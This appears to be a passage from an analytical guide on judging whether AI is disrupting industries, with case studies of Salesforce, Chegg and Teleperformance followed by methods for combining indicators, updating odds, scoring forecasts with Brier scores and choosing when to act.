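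Recurring revenue from Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of its launch. That growth is fast, but $1.5 billion is only about 3% of Salesforce's yearly revenue. Customers who buy Agentforce may also need fewer ordinary subscriptions, and a fall of 3% to 4% in the company's other revenue would offset all the revenue from Agentforce.

Salesforce could keep its customers' data and still lose revenue, unless it charges for each use by an AI agent instead of for each employee. In December, it released a plug-in that lets employees search and update Salesforce records through ChatGPT, and it has similar arrangements for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Salesforce says that customers' existing permissions and controls carry over. But if employees do their work in ChatGPT, their employer may ask why it should pay Salesforce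 for every one of them.

Henriques and his co-authors acknowledge that sceptics have changed their argument. Few sceptics now predict that software companies will disappear. Instead, they expect these companies to spend more to win customers, have less power over prices and earn lower margins. Henriques and his co-authors reject this argument too. Rising revenue would not disprove it, however, and a lasting fall in profits would count as disruption. Salesforce's net income fell slightly from a year earlier to $2.03 billion, even though revenue rose 13%. This is consistent with the sceptics' new argument, but one quarter with several acquisitions is weak support for it.

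Others think the fear came too early. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software. Contract lengths suggest similar timing. Between half and two-thirds of the three-year contracts in force in January 2026 will have come up for renewal by the second half of 2027, compared with less than a third by November 2026. Even Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir, whom Jose quotes among those who think the fear was overdone, said only that the collapse hadn't happened nearly as fast as some investors expected.

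The evidence so far shows little more than that customers did not leave quickly, and it was never likely to show more by the end of 2026. Sales are still growing at companies that charge per employee, such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, but their share prices still point to trouble, so it remains unclear whether AI will disrupt them.

### Chegg

Chegg's main product gives students step-by-step help with homework. Subscriptions started at $15.95 a month in 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg. ChatGPT could answer many of the same questions for free.

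On 1 May 2023, Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was hurting new customer growth. According to Fortune (2023), he said the company had seen no noticeable effect early in the year, but that students' interest in ChatGPT had jumped in March. The shares fell 48% the next day, according to Fortune (2025). Rosensweig later called himself a "poster child" for disruption by AI.

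Most of Chegg's fall from its peak share price happened before the warning. The shares peaked at $113 in February 2021, during the pandemic boom in online learning, and were at $25 by the start of 2023, according to EdScoop's *ChatGPT continues to hurt ‘homework helper’ Chegg*. ChatGPT was then a month old, so it can't have caused much of that 78% fall. The shares fell another 30% between January and the warning, when investors may have been worrying about AI.

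Chegg's revenue was also already shrinking. It was $187.6 million in the first quarter of 2023, down 7% from a year earlier, according to Fox Business' *Chegg shares tank on CEO’s AI warning*. Subscription revenue fell only 3%, so more than half of the lost revenue came from Chegg's other business, such as textbooks. A sceptic in May 2023 could reasonably have said that Chegg was blaming ChatGPT for older problems.

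The next three years settled the matter:

| Year | Revenue | Change | Subscribers during the year | Job cuts announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $767 million | −1% | 8.2 million | None on this scale |
| 2023 | $716 million | −7% | 7.7 million | 4% of staff |
| 2024 | $618 million | −14% | 6.6 million | 23% of staff, then a further 21% |
| 2025 | $377 million | −39% | Not comparable | About 640 jobs, or 56% of staff |

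Chegg (2026) reported the 2025 revenue and said its main homework service still had more than a million students. That figure is not comparable with the earlier totals because they count everyone who subscribed to any Chegg service during the year. Chegg had 595 employees at the end of 2025 and attributed that year's job cuts to tougher competition and students' use of generative AI (*Form 10-K*, 2026).

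Chegg's revenue fell 50.7% in the second quarter of 2026, to $51.85 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that revenue fell 40% in the third quarter, to $46.5 million, as revenue from student services halved from $60.2 million to $30.0 million. Chegg expects $38 million to $40 million in the fourth quarter, which should bring its 2026 revenue to about $200 million, roughly a quarter of the 2022 figure.

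Chegg has tried to replace the lost business with courses in job skills and languages. In February 2026 it forecast that the courses business would grow by more than 10% that year. In the third quarter its revenue fell by 6%.

#### Why revenue responded slowly

Chegg's revenue reacted slowly to ChatGPT, even though students can cancel a monthly subscription at any time. Full-year revenue fell 7% in 2023, the same rate as in the first quarter, when Rosensweig said ChatGPT had only begun to affect sign-ups. The decline became clearly faster only in 2024 and steep in 2025.

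The delay probably occurred because Chegg was losing new customers rather than existing subscribers. Chegg said in its annual report that customer turnover is high, mainly because students graduate, and that it must keep finding new customers. Existing subscribers who knew the product could stay for a year or two while fewer first-year students signed up. In February 2026, after losing 39% of its revenue in a year, Chegg still described its retention rates as high. An analyst who followed only retention would have missed the collapse, because the loss was in new customers, as Rosensweig had warned.

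Chegg's staff cuts came after its warning about sign-ups and the collapse in its share price, so they confirmed the problem for investors but gave no early notice of it. The company cut 4% of its staff in June 2023, the month after the shares collapsed, and made its first deep cuts a year later.

The share price, by contrast, was still a useful indicator after it had halved. Chegg's shares were about $9 after the warning and $0.68 on 3 November 2026, when the company was worth $74 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026). Anyone who sold the day after the collapse avoided a further loss of more than 90%. In December 2025 the New York Stock Exchange warned Chegg that its average share price had been below $1 for 30 trading days.

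#### Was AI the cause?

Chegg had a motive to blame AI, since that is easier than admitting mistakes, and it had other problems, such as the end of the pandemic boom. But those problems don't explain why its decline accelerated three years after students had returned to classrooms. Chegg also blamed changes in how search engines present results, which points to AI as well, because Google had begun using AI to answer questions at the top of the page. Chegg sued Google over this in 2025.

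In April 2023, before the warning, Chegg announced CheggMate, an AI tutor built on an OpenAI model. Having the technology did not help much, because students could get a similar service elsewhere for free.

General chatbots very likely took Chegg's customers, and paid homework help as a whole has very likely shrunk. Chegg lost many customers quickly, and its own list of competitors now also includes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, none of which is mainly an education company. Direct rivals such as Course Hero, Quizlet and Brainly might have picked up the customers instead, but they are private companies or charities that publish few accounts, so this is hard to check.

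### Teleperformance

Teleperformance, a French company that changed its name to TP in 2025, runs call centres for other companies and employs about half a million people. On 27 February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The next day Teleperformance's shares lost about a fifth of their value.

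The 700 agents equal about 0.14% of Teleperformance's staff, so losing their work alone could not justify the fall. Investors were reacting to the possibility that many other companies would do the same. In the valuation example with cash growing 4% a year, a 20% fall corresponds to losing about a third of the cash expected after year ten.

Investors had other reasons to be nervous about Teleperformance. Its shares had already lost more than two-thirds of their value since early 2022. They fell by about a third in a single day in November 2022, when Colombia's government announced an investigation into the company's working conditions there. Teleperformance had also just completed its purchase of Majorel, a large rival, and such acquisitions can go wrong.

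#### Revenue, margins and staff since

Teleperformance's reported revenue grew from €8.3 billion in 2023 to €10.3 billion in 2024, but almost all of the increase came from its acquisition of Majorel. Excluding the effects of acquisitions and exchange rates, revenue grew 2.6%. Growth on that basis slowed to between 1% and 2% in the first half of 2025.

Teleperformance's operating margin was about 15% in 2024, close to the combined companies' margin a year earlier. If clients had been forcing prices down by threatening to use AI, the margin should have narrowed. But Teleperformance may have lowered its prices and covered the difference with savings from the merger.

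Teleperformance's staff fell from about 500,000 at the end of 2023 to about 490,000 a year later. Both figures are rounded, so the change is uncertain. Removing duplicate jobs after the merger could also explain it. If revenue grew 2.6% with 2% fewer people, revenue per employee rose by almost 5%. Part of that must come from price rises that cover higher wages, so it can't all be due to AI.

Call centre clients often pay for the hours or calls they use, so revenue should respond faster than at a software company with three-year contracts. Teleperformance's revenue was still growing sixteen months after Klarna's announcement, which is evidence against a rapid collapse like Chegg's. But growth of 1% to 2% was probably less than the rise in wages and prices, so clients may already have been buying less work.

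#### What became of Klarna's claim

Klarna's AI assistant took on a large share of simple customer service conversations and kept it, but the company still needed people for difficult ones. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people for customer service again. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at the start.

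If other companies follow the same pattern, Teleperformance would lose simple, high-volume work and keep the more complicated calls, for which it can charge more. It could end up larger or smaller, depending on how quickly each kind of work changes, and the figures to mid-2025 don't show which. Two years of falling like-for-like revenue and a shrinking margin would be good evidence of disruption. Steady growth above the rate of wage rises would suggest investors were wrong in 2024.

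### The three cases side by side

| Case | Signal | Date | What followed | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US software companies | Share index fell more than 26% | Late January to April 2026 | Index recovered by 6 October and security firms' shares soared, but Salesforce and ServiceNow were still far down in late 2026 while their sales grew | False alarm for security firms, not settled for firms that charge per employee |
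| Chegg | Shares fell 48% in a day after a warning about new customers | 2 May 2023 | Revenue fell 7% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 39% in 2025, and by about half in 2026 on the company's forecast | The warning was right |
| Teleperformance | Shares fell about a fifth in a day after Klarna's announcement | 28 February 2024 | Like-for-like revenue grew 2.6% in 2024 and 1% to 2% in early 2025, with a margin of about 15% in 2024 | Not settled by mid-2025 |

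## Putting the signals together when they disagree

Share prices, hiring and revenue can conflict, as they did at large software companies in 2026. An analyst who trusts whichever indicator seems most convincing can justify almost any conclusion. It is safer to follow the same steps every time:

1. Write a checkable claim, like the earlier one about American retail banks.
2. Find the base rate for such a loss among comparable industries, over a period of the same length.
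3. Record each indicator against a comparison group.
4. List the rival causes that could explain each reading.
5. Update the probability, counting only what each indicator adds to the others.
6. Set a date to look again, and write down which readings would change the estimate.

The base rate should be calculated from ordinary industries too, not only from famous disruptions, which would make it far too high. AI may justify starting above the historical rate, since it can do some of the work in many industries at once. But the analyst should make that adjustment before looking at share prices, or excitement about AI could raise the estimate twice.

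### Updating with odds

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Suppose the base rate of disruption is 20%, and share prices in the industry then fall sharply relative to the comparison group. Such a fall occurs in 60% of industries heading for disruption and in 20% of the others, so it triples the odds of disruption from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

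Counting industries gives the same answer. Out of 100 industries, 20 are heading for disruption. The fall appears in 12 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80. So 12 of the 28 industries with a fall (43%) are heading for disruption, compared with eight of the 72 without one. The absence of a fall would therefore lower the probability to 11%.

Next, the industry's employers cut hiring, which is twice as likely under disruption as without it. If that two-to-one ratio still holds among industries whose shares have already fallen, the odds of disruption double to 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%.

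If the same rise in interest rates caused both the fall in share prices and the hiring cut, the hiring cut adds no evidence and the probability stays at 43%. Even 43% may be too high, because rising rates can lower share prices in industries that aren't heading for disruption. When rates are rising, share prices might fall this sharply in 75% of industries heading for disruption and 50% of the others. The fall would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving a probability of 27%. A good comparison group removes much of this problem, since its shares react to interest rates too.

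All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured them well for industries. Becker and Ivashina's work comes closest, but it measures defaults rather than lost business. An analyst should check how much the answer depends on the guesses. If sharp falls occur in 40% of the industries that escape disruption, instead of 20%, the first update gives 27%. If only the base rate changes, to 10%, it gives 25%.

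### What recession forecasters have learned

Economists have much better data for recessions than for AI disruption, and they have tested ways of combining indicators. Berge and Jordà (2011), in *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions*, used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method common in medicine. For every possible cutoff, they compared the share of recession months that an indicator caught with the share of other months in which it gave a false alarm. A looser cutoff catches more recession months but gives more false alarms, just as a doctor who orders a biopsy after any slightly raised blood test will find more cancers but also send more healthy patients for biopsies. The economist James Hamilton explains this trade-off in Econbrowser's *Receiver operating characteristics curve*.

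Plotting these pairs of figures gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the indicator separates recessions from growth. An area of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The area is the chance that the indicator looks worse in a random recession month than in a random month of growth.

The best cutoff for an indicator may not be its neutral point. In a survey of manufacturers' purchasing managers, a reading of 50 means that as many report improvement as deterioration, but the best cutoff for calling a recession is 44.7 if false alarms and missed recessions matter equally. Likewise, a small drop in an industry's job postings shouldn't count as a signal of disruption just because postings fell.

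#### Each indicator has its own horizon

In *Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Berge (2013) calculated the areas for 18 indicators using US data from 1973 to 2013. The table shows four of them.

| Indicator | Recession now | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly job gains | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| New claims for unemployment benefits | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Share index | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
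| Gap between long-term and short-term interest rates | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Job gains are a good guide to whether the economy is in recession now, but they don't help predict a recession a year ahead. The slope of the yield curve (the gap between long- and short-term interest rates) is a poor guide to the present but a good predictor a year ahead. Berge and Jordà (2010), in *Future Recession Risks*, found that the Conference Board's leading index predicted recessions no better than a coin toss beyond ten months. One reason is that the index gives each component the same weight at every forecast horizon.

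Berge also found that a simple average dilutes the useful indicators. At a 12-month horizon, the average of all 18 scored 0.86, less than the interest-rate gap alone. Weighting the indicators by how well they had fitted past recessions worked better at most horizons. An industry analyst should therefore avoid averaging share prices, hiring and revenue into one index. New customers should count for more than this quarter's revenue when a claim has four years left to run, and for less when it has six months left.

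Lead times from recession forecasting don't carry over to industry disruption. Berge found that share prices did little to predict recessions a year ahead, but BlackBerry's shares began falling almost three years before its revenue did.

#### Overlapping signals

Berge, Elias and Jordà (2011), in an update of *Future Recession Risks*, added foreign indicators to their US ones. They first removed from the foreign data whatever was correlated with the American index, to avoid counting the same information twice. They then treated domestic and foreign risks as independent, with either enough to bring a recession. The foreign risk peaked at about 45% and the domestic risk at about 30%, but the combined estimate for early 2012 was above 50%. No recession came, though one miss doesn't discredit a forecast of slightly more than even odds.

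The coin method suits separate threats, such as an AI product and a change in the law, because either could cause the loss. It doesn't suit several indicators of one threat, because each new indicator can only raise the total, even if it is reassuring. Using odds instead allows a reassuring indicator to lower the estimate.

Indicators with excellent records can also fail together. In an August 2026 paper, U.S. Bank notes that in the current cycle, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates gave its first false recession signal since 1959. The Conference Board's index was wrong too, and the Sahm rule, which is based on rising unemployment, was wrong for the first time. Anyone who multiplied the odds for each of these signals would have been almost certain of a recession, but none happened.

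#### The danger of choosing the earliest warning

In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, Michaillat (2025) combined two series, unemployment and job vacancies, in 95,832 ways. Only 1,028 of the combinations identified all 15 US recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. He then tested 34 methods of choosing among such combinations, using only data from before each recession. The methods that favoured the earliest warnings did worst.

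A recession rule with a perfect record, used in one detection procedure from 1995 to 2022, mistook the weak labour market of 2023–2024 for a recession. Its replacement measures the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies and uses the smaller of the two, so it signals a recession only when both have occurred. An industry analyst could similarly require both hiring and new customers to fall before treating AI disruption as serious.

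Unemployment and vacancies come from separate surveys, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Combining them reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for a single cause that moves both, as interest rates can move share prices and hiring.

There is no official list of industry disruptions for testing rules that combine indicators. Elaborate weights would therefore reflect chance features of a handful of cases, so a few rough multipliers chosen in advance are easier to defend.

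### Four patterns

| Pattern | What it fits | Rival explanation | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and hiring fall, revenue holds | Early disruption that contracts or price rises are hiding | Higher interest rates | New customers, compared with those of firms equally sensitive to interest rates |
| Share prices fall, hiring and revenue hold | A threat that investors see before managers do | Mistaken fear, or funds selling the whole sector | Whether the firms that AI could most easily replace fell furthest, then their new sales over the next year |
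| Hiring falls, share prices and revenue rise | Incumbents gaining from automation | Price rises hiding a loss of customers | Sales volume per employee, which rises if AI is doing the work |
| All three fall | Disruption under way | A recession or a slump in the industry's market | Newcomers' sales, which should grow under disruption and fall in a slump |

Large software companies' share prices fell in early 2026 while their revenue held steady. Steady revenue is stronger evidence against disruption when customers can leave every month than when they sign three-year contracts. Revenue can also fall before share prices, as it did at the directory publisher Idearc.

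The third pattern can turn into the first if competition forces companies to pass the savings from automation on to customers, so the prices they charge are worth checking each year even when the shares are doing well.

### An invented example: tax preparation

Investors already worry about AI in tax preparation. Shares in Intuit, which makes TurboTax, fell 12% in August 2026 after a cautious forecast raised fears that AI was doing measurable damage, according to *Intuit Sinks 12% as AI Disruption Fears Spread From TurboTax to QuickBooks* (Moadel, 2026).

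The firms and figures here are invented. Ten chains employ people to prepare customers' tax returns for a fee. The claim is that AI will cause the chains to prepare at least 15% fewer paid returns in year 5 than in year 0, with no recovery in year 6. The analyst looks at comparable consumer services, in this case opticians and car-repair chains with similar growth and debt, and finds that new technology took that much business from 10% of them over earlier five-year periods.

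Each May, after the tax season, the analyst records the change in each indicator since year 0 and multiplies the odds by the number in brackets.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, relative to comparison group | −25% (×3) | −8% (×0.5) | −20% (×1.5) |
| Job postings, relative to comparison group | −2% (×0.8) | −18% (×1.5) | −30% (×1) |
| First-time customers | −1% (×1) | −12% (×3) | −26% (×2) |
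| Paid returns | 0% | −3% | −7% |
| Revenue | +6% | +9% | +10% |
| Odds of disruption | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Probability | 21% | 38% | 64% |

The odds start at 0.11, which is a probability of 10%. In year 1, the fall in share prices triples them. Steady hiring reduces them a little, because some managers who expected to lose customers would already have cut hiring.

In year 2 the shares recover most of their loss, so the analyst halves the odds. Job postings have dropped, but the chains have also bought software that fills in returns. Automation is a strong rival explanation for the drop, so the analyst multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The number of first-time customers normally varies by 2% or 3% a year, so a 12% drop is the strongest evidence so far, and it raises the probability overall despite the recovery in the shares.

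In year 3 the government simplifies tax returns, so fewer people need help. To check how much of the customer loss this explains, the analyst looks at self-employed customers, whose returns are as complicated as before. First-time customers in this group are down 22%, so the new rules explain only a small part of the loss. The analyst still lowers the multiplier from 3 to 2 to allow for their effect, and gives no weight to the further drop in job postings, because chains with fewer customers need fewer staff.

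Paid returns and revenue have no multipliers because they follow from customer numbers and prices. Revenue keeps growing only because the chains raise prices by 6% a year. Four in five customers still come back each year, and the whole loss comes from having fewer first-time customers. As at Chegg, an analyst who watched only retention would have missed the loss.

If the number of first-time customers stays 26% below its year 0 level, paid returns will be down 14% by year 5, just short of the 15% in the claim. The claim will come true only if the chains attract even fewer new customers or start losing existing ones, which is a good reason not to put its probability much above 64%. The analyst also decides in advance to halve the odds, lowering the probability to 47%, if first-time customers recover to 15% below year 0 by the next May.

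The result depends heavily on the multipliers. An analyst who trusted each signal about half as much, and so took the square root of every multiplier, would reach only 31% in year 3.

### Keeping score

Nobody can prove a single forecast of 64% right or wrong, but an analyst can score a collection of forecasts. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to do this in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the version now in common use, the Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 64% forecast would score 0.13 if the tax chains lose the business and 0.41 if they don't.

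Suppose three analysts judge the same ten industries, and AI disrupts two of them.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the base rate | 20% for all ten | 0.16 |
| Cautious | 60% for the two disrupted industries and two others, 10% for the other six | 0.11 |
| Bold | 100% for the same four, 0% for the other six | 0.20 |

The cautious and bold analysts picked the same four industries, but the bold analyst scored worse than the one who ignored every indicator, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the score on average. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by reporting 60% and 0.40 by reporting 100%, where lower is better.

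Ten industries are too few to show that one analyst is better than another, especially if the same advances in AI affect most of them. Claims about disruption also take years to settle, so shorter-term forecasts help, such as whether the number of first-time customers will fall by another 10% before next May. An analyst should score forecasts made years ahead separately from those made just before the deadline, since the late ones are much easier.

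### Choosing when to act

The probability at which someone should act depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and L the extra cost of acting too late. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of waiting is higher:

p × L > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose an employee of one of the tax chains is considering a $5,000 course in another trade. If the chains keep their customers, she will have wasted the money. If they lose them and she hasn't retrained, being late will cost her $20,000 more than taking the course now. She should therefore enrol once the probability that the chains lose their customers passes 5,000 ÷ 25,000 = 20%, which happens in year 1, when it is 21%. Someone for whom both mistakes cost the same should wait until it passes 50%, in year 3.

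People who can't say how much worse one mistake is than another can work it out from the risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

When a group uses the signals, nobody may know how the harm of a missed warning compares with that of a false alarm. *Evaluating EWIs*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on warnings of banking crises, deals with this by considering only thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises, then picking the one with the fewest false alarms per correct warning. An analyst would need a record of many industries to do the same.

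Anyone who issues warnings should also consider that false alarms can make people less likely to heed later ones. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled this effect for weather warnings and found that forecasters should wait for a higher probability before warning than the costs alone would suggest.

Shareholders need a different rule, because the share price already includes other investors' estimates. If the price of a tax chain implies a 50% chance of disruption and an analyst's estimate is 38%, the shares are cheap, even though 38% is almost four times the base rate. The shareholder should sell only if the analyst's probability is higher than the one the price implies. That implied probability is also uncertain, as the valuation example showed.
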